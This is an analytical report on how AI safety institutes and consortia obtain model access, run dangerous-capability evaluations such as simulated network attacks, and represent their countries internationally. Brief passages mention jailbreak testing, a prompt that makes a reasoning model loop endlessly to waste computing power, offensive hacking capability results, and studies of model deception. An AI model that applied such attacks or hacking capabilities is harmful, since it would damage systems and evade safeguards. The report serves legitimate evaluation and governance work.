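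In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its first choice and says it may use its new powers where talks are not sufficient. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 are a doubtful example of the act in practical use, although Clubic presents them as an early one. The negotiations began months before the powers took effect, and the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive" work with Anthropic, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*. The threat of a formal demand may still have helped, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

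The act gives this power to the Commission, not to national institutes such as INESIA. INESIA's members could still use the legal route indirectly, because the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It usually appoints them after an open call and can keep a standing list of them. Inria or the testing laboratory LNE could apply, but INESIA itself could not accept an appointment because it has no legal personality.

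The Commission has to consider whether an expert had contracts with the developer concerned, or with any other developer, during at least the previous 12 months. A laboratory that had signed a voluntary access agreement with OpenAI might therefore have to explain that contract before it could test an OpenAI model for the Commission. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts with such contracts, but a consortium that wants to test models both under voluntary agreements and for the Commission would be wise to keep some qualified people outside its agreements with developers.

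### Access through open weights

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Testers don't need the developer's permission, can keep their test questions private, and can run the model for as long as they like. This benefits a consortium more than a government office, because every member can download the same files without signing anything. Members still need computers powerful enough to run a large model, or money to rent them.

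Testing only open-weight models has two serious limits. The most capable models in the UK institute's tests have always been closed, so the consortium will be studying abilities that closed models already have in a stronger form. It will also be testing models after their release. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. An open release is especially hard to reverse, because once people have copied the weights, the developer can neither withdraw the model nor repair its safeguards in every copy.

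| Route | Who can use it | Usual timing | Main difficulty for a consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Anyone the developer trusts | Before or after release | Each member may need its own agreement |
| Legal power | In the EU, the Commission and the experts it appoints | When the Commission has legal grounds | National consortia do not hold the power |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | After release | No influence over the release |

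### Secrets and classified material

Testers have to protect the developer's secrets, such as the abilities of an unreleased model, and their own, such as the test questions. If the questions leak, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test becomes unreliable. A consortium needs common security rules for all its members, including rules on who may see which files and who reports a leak, whereas a government office can apply one set of rules to all its staff.

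Tests that involve classified material are harder to run. A state might want to know whether a model can help attack a particular military network or supply a missing step in the design of a nuclear weapon. Only people with a security clearance may write the test questions, because the questions reveal what the state knows. A consortium may still be able to do this work, even though most academics have no clearance and universities are full of visitors.

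INESIA is a counterexample, because its member ANSSI already has the staff, rooms and working practices that secret work requires. ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN, which also oversees France's rules for defence secrets. ANSSI deals with cyber-attacks on the state and, as Strubel told the inquiry, assesses the security risks whenever a foreign investor wants to buy into a French cybersecurity company.

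However, ANSSI's clearance does not extend to its partners. Inria's researchers and LNE's engineers would each need clearance and an approved place to work before they could join a classified test. The simplest arrangement would be for ANSSI to write the secret questions, run them alone and give the others a summary. That would work, but this part of the evaluation would then be the work of a government agency rather than the consortium, and the other members could not check the result. ANSSI specialises in cybersecurity, and none of the four members specialises in nuclear or biological weapons, so INESIA would have to bring in another state body for those subjects.

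If the model runs on the developer's servers, testers send every classified question to a private company, probably a foreign one. Security clearance does not prevent this. The testers need the weights on a computer that the state controls, or at least a reliable guarantee that the developer keeps no record of the questions. Open-weight models meet this requirement immediately, and the Commission can demand the equivalent by law. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer has to agree to it.

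A consortium can handle classified material if at least one member is a security agency, although that agency will do most of the classified work. A consortium of universities alone would have to build this capacity from scratch.

### Running a test: the simulated network attack

The UK institute (AISI) carried out a full evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos, in the spring of 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag hacking challenges, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

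Such challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine many. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. It represents a company's network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

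Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who let it run longer might get further.

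The institute cautions that its range had no human defenders, no software that reacts to an intruder, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside, but not whether it could beat a well-defended one. The model also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part, so this failure reveals little about its skill with industrial systems.

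Ten attempts is also a small number. By a standard statistical calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more informative because every attempt contributes to it, including failed ones.

The institute does not explain how it obtained the model, but it must have used a voluntary agreement. The weights were not public, Anthropic had limited the model to a small group of partners, and the institute has no legal power to demand access. Clubic described ENISA as the first public body outside the United States and Britain to get the model, which also implies that Anthropic had let British officials use it.

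A consortium could run the same test if it had the range, but building a range takes specialists in several kinds of attack who work together for a long time. The consortium also needs common software. For some of this, members can use Inspect, the evaluation software that the UK institute publishes. INESIA plans to build its own shared software and hardware.

### Testing without permission: Chinese open-weight models

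The UK institute's second major test of 2026 would be easier for a consortium to copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed American models of different ages. If an open model scored about as well as a closed one released five months earlier, AISI put the gap at five months.

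The institute used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. A technically minded beginner might solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest were for people with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

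Both models also attempted "The Last Ones", with ten runs each and the same budget as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. The institute estimated the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

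| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on the 70 short tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on "The Last Ones" | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Estimated cost of one run on the range | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost for the comparable Claude model | $85 | $85 |

The institute treats results from the range as weaker evidence than results from the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. The number of steps a model completes on a range also doesn't show whether it stalled because it couldn't break into the next computer or because it lost track of a long plan. The testers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they probably underestimated these models slightly. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers just asked again.

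This test used open weights. The closed models in the comparison had been released months earlier and had advertised prices, so the comparison did not require pre-release access. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also used open weights to test GLM-5.2. In July 2026 it judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2. The two offices found similar gaps using different tests, which makes both results more credible.

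The institute estimates that ten runs on the range would cost about $460 for GLM-5.2 and about $12 for V4-Pro, which any laboratory can afford. Writing the 70 tasks, building the range and keeping both secret costs far more, so a consortium would save most by sharing this work between members.

### Checking, reporting and repeating

Someone should check a score for mistakes before it is published. A model may have found the answer through a loophole, or failed because the test software crashed. Colleagues who check each other's work in a government office may share the same assumptions. A consortium has an advantage because one member can run the test and another, with a different employer and different habits, can try to reproduce the result. For this, the consortium has to plan for the second member's time and extend the access agreement to that member. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want countries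 to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable and others can review them. Members of a consortium could practise this among themselves.

A consortium needs rules on who writes the test report, who sees it first and whether members may publish a dissenting view. Reporting is simpler for a government office because one organisation approves the text. A consortium also has to decide what to leave out. A precise account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers, but a report without model names or methods gives the public little to use.

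Testers then have to start again, often sooner than expected. The AI Security Institute tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck on its own, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before, which also suggests that the model improved. The later version kept the same name, so an institute that tests only new releases would have missed the improvement. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

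A government office can keep the same range, software and staff ready for a model's next version, but the members of a consortium have to agree in advance who maintains each test and who pays to rerun it.

### What CnAISDA's members have tested

CAICT has the most regular testing programme of CnAISDA's eight members. It started its safety benchmark in April 2024. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* examined whether the developers of three Chinese safety benchmarks still maintained them, and found that CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated. In July 2025 CAICT published coding safety results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

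CAICT also tested DeepSeek's R1 with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. ChinAI reports that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new kind of content risk. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so unacceptable text can appear in its reasoning even when the answer is harmless. CAICT found that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which it did not name, produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it.

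That omission is typical, since CAICT anonymises most of its results. Companies may be more willing to take part if a poor score will not embarrass them, but a buyer cannot use an anonymous score to avoid a dangerous model. CAICT promised to issue certificates and publish results for the 2026 round, which has tests in June and July. The round covers a range of subjects, including coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms developers use to build models. Many of these tests help companies show that a product is reliable, and they are more like LNE's work than like the British network attack.

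Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is closer to the British kind. Its researchers assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages, according to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They examined risks that Chinese evaluators had rarely studied, including deliberate deception and help with chemical or biological weapons. Clark found the subjects and findings very similar to those of Western work. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used Inspect, the UK institute's software, which makes its methods easier for foreigners to follow. The laboratory worked with Concordia AI rather than with another member of the association.

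The same article describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a convener of other researchers, and CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory as evaluators. In March 2025 the United States put the academy on the Entity List, which prohibits organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. An American developer would therefore take a legal risk by letting the academy test an unreleased model. If CnAISDA asked for access on behalf of all its members, the developer would probably insist on excluding the academy.

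Researchers at Peking University, another member, found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a mathematical tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason without ever stopping. Random characters sometimes had the same effect. An attacker could use such prompts to waste a company's computing power. Like the other Chinese tests, this work came from one institution.

### The industry ministry's benchmark and developers' disclosure

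In July 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology started another safety benchmark and assigned it to the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is outside CnAISDA. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the centre was looking for companies and experts to help build it. The centre published its notice on a Monday and wanted applications by Tuesday, so it may already have had partners in mind.

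The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories and measure six qualities: content safety, agreement with human values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The developers plan to look for invented facts, data leaks and jailbreaks through a combination of human review, stress tests and fuzzing, in which software sends a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. The six qualities don't include dangerous abilities such as hacking or weapons design, although some of the 31 risks may involve them.

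The centre justified the project by saying that existing frameworks do not meet the country's needs. CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, had already been running its own benchmark for more than two years. The ministry may want something more standardised, or two of its institutions may be competing. Either way, the ministry did not use the association to combine their work. No results from the new benchmark are publicly known.

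Chinese developers publish little about their own tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. It found published safety results for 31 specific, named models, or 3.6% of the total, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the remaining 13 presumably had statements too general to count.

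These numbers measure only what developers disclose. A company may test privately, and an institute may test a model without the company's help, as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have done. The count also seems to give a minor variant the same weight as a major new model, since the nine companies averaged about 95 releases each. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, though some publish long safety reports for their main models. The finding still makes outside testing in China more important. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a frontier text model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

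### What INESIA's members have tested

The French members, especially LNE, have more experience testing products than frontier models. ANSSI's methods for testing the security of AI products were still under review in August 2026, when it invited outside specialists to bid to give a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). A second opinion is sensible because private auditors will later use these methods, and a mistake would affect every product they test. The call for bids also suggests that routine testing had not begun.

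PANAME, a privacy project started in June 2025, is the clearest example of French institutions sharing a technical task. It involves three INESIA members and the data protection authority, CNIL, which is not a member. Clubic's *La CNIL et l'ANSSI s'unissent pour traquer ce que l'IA retient* describes a free software library for checking whether a model has memorised personal data from its training. A tester can look for statistical traces inside the model or try to extract the data with ordinary questions. The result has legal consequences because European data protection law applies to a model that can reproduce personal data.

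CNIL manages the project and handles the law, ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, PEReN writes the software library, and an Inria project provides scientific direction. Companies and public bodies could apply until 28 March 2026 to try the library on their own models. The partners get access to the models, and in exchange a company that passes has evidence for its lawyers. This is a good model for dividing work between institutions, but it deals with privacy and did not need INESIA.

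INESIA has not published any frontier-model tests comparable to the British ones, although some of its members take part in the Network's joint testing exercises. Inria's research programme on evaluation began only in autumn 2026. An open-weight model would be the obvious starting point for the French members. Inria or PEReN could download GLM-5.2, ANSSI could design the attacks, and LNE could check that the results were repeatable, all without asking Z.ai, the model's developer, for permission.

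### A worked example: four members, five developers and ten days

A joint test of an unreleased model would need more preparation. Suppose four institutions form a consortium and want pre-release access from five developers. They need 20 agreements if each member signs its own with each developer, but only five if a coordinator may sign for everyone. A fifth member would add five more agreements in the first case and none in the second.

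The coordinator can do this only if the members also have a contract with each other covering confidentiality and liability. That brings the total to six documents, still far fewer than 20.

Suppose a developer offers the consortium ten days with a new model before release. The members spend the first three days deciding who will test what. They need the last two to merge their results, because each member has used its own software and its own way of counting successes. That leaves five days for testing.

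Standing agreements can save most of this time. If the members have already decided who tests hacking, who tests biology and so on, they can begin on the first morning and save three days. If they have also agreed on shared software and a standard format for results, merging the results might take one day instead of two.

| Preparation before the window | Assigning work | Testing | Merging results |
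|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| Standing division of work | 0 days | 8 days | 2 days |
| Standing division of work and common software | 0 days | 9 days | 1 day |

The extra four days matter because some tests depend on the results of others. Four teams working at once can run many separate tests in five days, but if one team finds a jailbreak on the third day, the hacking team should repeat its tests with it. The developer then needs time to repair the safeguards, and the testers need time to attack the repaired version. With only five days, the testers would probably have to stop after the first attack and accept the developer's claim that the repair worked without testing it, as the UK institute had to do with GPT-5.5.

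Standing agreements have drawbacks. Members have to keep staff available for a model that may arrive in any month, and a fixed division of work will not cover a danger that nobody expected. The coordinator therefore needs the right to reassign a test without renegotiating, because a ten-day window leaves no time for that.

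## Who represents the country abroad

AI safety institutes (AISIs) also deal with foreign counterparts, which can require authority from the state as well as technical skill. A scientist from a member university can describe a new test at a conference in Seoul without asking her government, but she can't promise that her country will warn others about a dangerous model. Representing a country involves five tasks: attending meetings, sharing methods, exchanging confidential results, notifying other countries of incidents, and making commitments. A consortium can do some of these alone, needs a mandate (written authority from the state to act for the country on a stated subject) for others, and has to leave the rest to a ministry.

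### Which tasks need a mandate

Any consortium can send people to a scientific meeting, but at a meeting between countries the government holds the seat and has to decide who fills it.

Sharing methods also needs no special authority. A consortium can publish a test or advice on testing once its members agree on the text, and foreign evaluators can judge its quality for themselves.

Confidential results are harder to share. If French testers discover that an unreleased American model is unusually good at hacking, their agreement with the developer probably forbids them from telling their Japanese colleagues unless it also covers foreign institutes. The Japanese side also has to know who in France will be responsible if anything it sends back leaks. A mandate can settle this by naming the body that receives such material and the ministry responsible for that body. If the results are classified,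 the two governments also need a security agreement, which a consortium cannot sign. Results from open-weight models are much easier to share because no developer's contract covers them.

A country has to know about an AI incident before it can warn others. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says the United States and China would each have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. A research consortium can't compel companies to report or set that threshold with another government. Triolo also expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, who could come from existing safety institutions or new regulators. A consortium could therefore examine the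 evidence and advise on how serious an incident is, while a ministry decides whether to send the warning. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks warnings about the gravest incidents, such as one that affects the control of nuclear weapons, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

A consortium can commit its own members, for example to report results in a common format. Only the government can commit the country.

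| Task | Can a research consortium do it? | What the state has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | Alone at scientific meetings; with a mandate at meetings between countries | The choice of representative |
| Sharing methods | Alone | Nothing, unless the methods contain secrets |
| Exchanging confidential results | With a mandate | A responsible ministry; a security agreement for classified results |
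| Notifying incidents | No, but it can give technical advice | Reporting duties for companies, a threshold and a decision to send the warning |
| Making commitments | Only for its own members' work | The signature or public word of someone who can bind the government |

### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

Most cooperation between AISIs takes place in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting, a two-day conference in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the American National Standards Institute's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the United States was the first chair. The members chose three subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, tests of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), and risk assessments for advanced systems.

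The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singer and colleagues note that $3.8 million of the Network's initial $11 million was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration largely dismantled in 2025. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests joint funding, which could pay for a secretariat and help members with few resources join working groups.

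In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the new name as a sharper focus on the science of testing. The name leaves out "safety" and "institutes". It also describes the group's work more accurately, since the members mostly discuss how to test models and leave governments to decide which risks to accept.

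The United States stayed in the Network after the change. In February 2026, the Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST, the American standards agency, also released the list, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed their first guidance document on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the guidance. Under the guidance, evaluators should first define what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks. To make results comparable, they should control the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. The document also covers elicitation, which means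 drawing out a model's best possible performance, and explains how to keep logs and find faults in a test. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

NAAIMES (2026), named after the Network's initials, is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. It lists businesses and governments outside the Network among those that will need good evaluators. An Indian or Chinese laboratory can therefore follow the guidance without belonging to the Network, but it cannot vote on the next version.

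### Seats held by consortia and host institutes

The Network's members are countries and the EU, and a government can join before it has an institute, as France, Australia and Kenya did. A consortium that works in the Network therefore takes part through its government's existing membership.

In at least three countries, the national AI safety body is not a government office. INESIA represents France with the authority of its two supervisors, one of which acts for the prime minister. If the supervisors approve a text, foreign institutes can reasonably treat it as France's view, even though INESIA cannot sign a contract. Singapore's institute is a university centre, but the state agency IMDA designated it and partners with it, so questions beyond research can go to IMDA. South Korea's institute is part of a state-funded research organisation and has a basis in law. Canada is a partial fourth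 case, since researchers outside government do much of the work but a small office in the ministry deals with foreign partners.

France is also represented indirectly by the EU's AI Office, which holds the Union's seat. The AI Office enforces the AI Act, so it can tell other members what European law will require of developers. INESIA can only contribute methods and findings on such matters.

Three of these bodies wrote papers on questions the Network had left open in February, and the UK institute summarised the papers after the Seoul meeting. Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system, such as a chatbot with its filters and connected tools, instead of the model alone. It recommends using realistic test environments and representative data, and scoring both the result and how the system reached it. The scores would come from a mix of fixed rules, other language models and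 people.

The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous details, such as datasets on weapons or cyber-attacks and techniques for defeating safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers, and developers' models might learn the test answers.

INESIA has written about testing with limited time, computing power, access and expertise. It recommends that evaluators first establish who will use the results, for which decision, and what finding would change that decision. They should then run light tests, go deeper only where they find a signal, and state the limits of the work when they report it.

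The papers are good evidence that a consortium or university centre can share methods as well as a government office can. They provide little evidence about the harder tasks, because all three papers give advice, and none required a government to accept an obligation or reveal a secret.

### India and China outside the Network

Neither India nor China was on the Network's list of members in July 2026. The reason for India's absence is not publicly known. Its institute did not yet formally exist, but that does not explain the absence, since Kenya joined without one. India's electronics ministry could take a seat itself and bring in the partner institutions later. The country has shown interest in other international work. It hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the month the Network published its agreed practices, and Indian delegates attended CnAISDA's closed meeting in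 Shanghai that July. Outside the Network, India has no formal part in guidance that evaluators elsewhere may adopt, although it wants tests to reflect its own languages.

CnAISDA calls itself China's counterpart to foreign AISIs but does not meet them in their main forum. Singer and colleagues think the association still marks a change in Chinese policy. China has traditionally preferred to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, but CnAISDA signalled that it would also deal directly with other countries' institutes.

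Some foreign institutions have dealt with Chinese organisations individually. The UK institute has approached some, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). These contacts don't require Network membership or a Chinese body that can speak for all the others. For a foreign tester, which laboratory it works with may matter more than who represents China.

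### The US–China dialogue on AI

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they started a new dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, and politicians responsible for the economy led it. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a round of trade negotiations that also covered AI. On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

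Xi Jinping was visiting Washington at the time, and at the end of the visit the governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would next meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and that the parties could discuss the question further, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

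In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports plans to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. An AISI could do much of this work, but the published accounts of who led the talks mention neither CnAISDA nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

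CnAISDA's members may still have a supporting role. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. CAICT, the member with the most regular testing programme, belongs to a ministry and would be a plausible source of technical staff. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage"), reported that the next round was set for 27 November and that the teams were still arranging the agenda and participants.

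Before that date, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Only heads of state or their representatives could make such a promise, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell what counts as a major operation or how much a person has to do to be "involved", so they can't check whether the promise is kept.

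The experts in VOA's report on the incident channel had modest expectations before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. CnAISDA's scientists have held such conversations for years, so their absence from the accounts is more notable.

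### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's other large project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, belongs even more clearly to the state. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and the Chinese government wanted its headquarters there. The organisation's stated concerns include help for developing countries and common rules for AI. Its 29 founding signatories in July 2026 were countries, and a network of universities and laboratories cannot join as a member. CnAISDA's scientists could serve on expert committees or run training courses, but governments would decide what the organisation did with the scientists' advice.

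| Forum | Who represents China | Who represents the others | What the representatives can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA's meetings | Scientists and policy experts from its members | Foreign institutes, officials and researchers | Share methods and discuss risks |
| US–China AI dialogue | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Set up an incident channel and negotiate for their governments |
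| World AI Cooperation Organization | The Chinese government | Governments of the other signatories | Take decisions under the founding agreement |
| The Network | Nobody | Government offices, consortia and host institutes of ten members | Agree on guidance and test models together |

### The Beijing Academy and the US Entity List

An American developer or institute that wanted to work with CnAISDA as a whole would face a legal obstacle, because the Beijing Academy is on the US Entity List. Anyone who wants to supply the academy with goods, software or technical information under US export controls has to apply for a licence. The rule also applies in other countries if the technology is American. Information that is already public is generally exempt.

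The academy's researchers can therefore attend an open conference and read the Network's guidance, but confidential exchanges are more difficult. A British institute with unpublished technical details of an American model might need a US licence before passing them to the academy. The Entity List might not prevent the institute from sharing them with another CnAISDA member, though the developer's contract and other export rules still could.

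A foreign partner that works with a consortium instead of a single government office has to check every member and find out whether material sent to one will reach the others. CnAISDA has no published rules on this, so a cautious lawyer would assume that anything sent to the association might reach the academy. The members could solve much of the problem by choosing one of them, such as Tsinghua University, to receive restricted material and promising in writing to keep it there. Foreign partners could also deal directly with the members they trust, but CnAISDA would then have little purpose as a common contact.

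The listing is only part of the difficulty. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers worried that technical cooperation might improve China's military abilities, and that members of Congress had proposed limits on joint AI research. Relations were not much easier by November 2026. The Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres, four days before Bessent described the agreement on military AI.

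### The uses and costs of an ambiguous status

CnAISDA claims to represent China, but no ministry has publicly taken responsibility for it. Supporters of this arrangement can argue that it lets scientists discuss a risk frankly without committing their government, and lets foreign officials meet them without appearing to make a concession to Beijing. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has long held unofficial talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

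Unofficial channels are also harder to close. In August 2022, China suspended official climate talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The AI dialogue may be similarly vulnerable because it is part of the trade negotiations. Mint reports that the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. A quarrel over tariffs early in 2027 could therefore interrupt the AI talks, though conversations between scientists might continue.

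Critics can answer that the channel carries very little. Nobody has to act on what CnAISDA's experts hear, and a foreign institute that shared a secret could not know who would be responsible if it leaked. When the United States and China wanted a way to warn each other, they set up a channel between senior politicians.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because the United States also chose its treasury secretary to represent it over its own AISI, whose official status is clear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China, which probably explains his role better than any view about safety institutes. Politicians would tend to lead talks between rival powers even if a ministry backed CnAISDA.

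Giving CnAISDA a clearer status would change less than either side suggests. It can already attend meetings and share methods, and the Chinese government would handle incident warnings and national commitments itself in any case. A clearer status would mainly affect the exchange of confidential results, because a foreign partner needs an authority that is responsible for them. China could give one member a narrow mandate to exchange test results and leave the rest of the association informal. This would preserve most of the freedom that supporters value, although Beijing could suspend the mandate in a dispute.

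### A precedent from measurement science

Governments have long let several laboratories represent one country in metrology, the science of measurement. France's national metrology institute is a network. LNE, the testing laboratory that belongs to INESIA, coordinates it and shares the work with other institutions. For example, the Paris Observatory is responsible for time and frequency, and a laboratory of the atomic energy commission (CEA) is responsible for ionising radiation. Each institution has a defined subject, so a foreign company can tell which one represents France on that subject.

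National metrology institutes cooperate internationally under a mutual recognition arrangement that their directors signed in 1999. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, supports it. One national institute signs for each country, and it can add "designated institutes" that hold the national standards for particular quantities. The arrangement is technical and is not a treaty, but the directors signed with their governments' approval, so the institutes can recognise each other's measurements without asking a ministry about every certificate.

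An institute has to earn this recognition. It takes part in comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object or quantity. The organisers calculate a reference value and, for each laboratory, the difference between its result and that value:

*d* = *x* − *x*<sub>ref</sub>

Here *x* is the laboratory's result and *x*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference value. They also calculate the uncertainty of *d* at a confidence level of about 95%. Suppose a laboratory finds that a one-kilogram weight is 50 micrograms too heavy, while the reference value is 20 micrograms too heavy, so the difference is 30 micrograms. If the uncertainty of that difference is 40 micrograms, the laboratory's result agrees with the reference value within the expected error. If the uncertainty is only 10 micrograms, the laboratory has probably made a mistake or claimed too much precision.

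The institute also needs a quality system, with documented procedures and trained staff. Experts from other institutes review that system and the institute's claims about what it can measure and how precisely. The BIPM then publishes the accepted claims in a public database. Foreign laboratories can trust a designated institute because they can see its subject, results and limits of precision.

Countries could fairly easily use the same kind of designation for AI evaluation. France could name ANSSI for tests of hacking ability and LNE for checks on whether results are repeatable, and the Network could publish a list of such roles. Singapore and South Korea have each already named a host institute, but it covers the whole field.

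The scientific conditions are much harder to meet. A kilogram means the same in Paris and Beijing, but there is no agreed unit for a model's ability to help an attacker. Two institutes may both report a success rate for hacking after testing different skills. The model being tested can also change, as it did when a later version of Mythos Preview performed better under the same name. Testers can calculate the error from running a test only a few times, but they can't easily calculate how much better a model would have done with other instructions or more computing time. The Network's guidance on settings, scoring and elicitation should reduce these differences, and its joint testing exercises resemble the comparisons in metrology. But unlike in metrology, no system reviews each institute's procedures and publishes what that institute can reliably measure.

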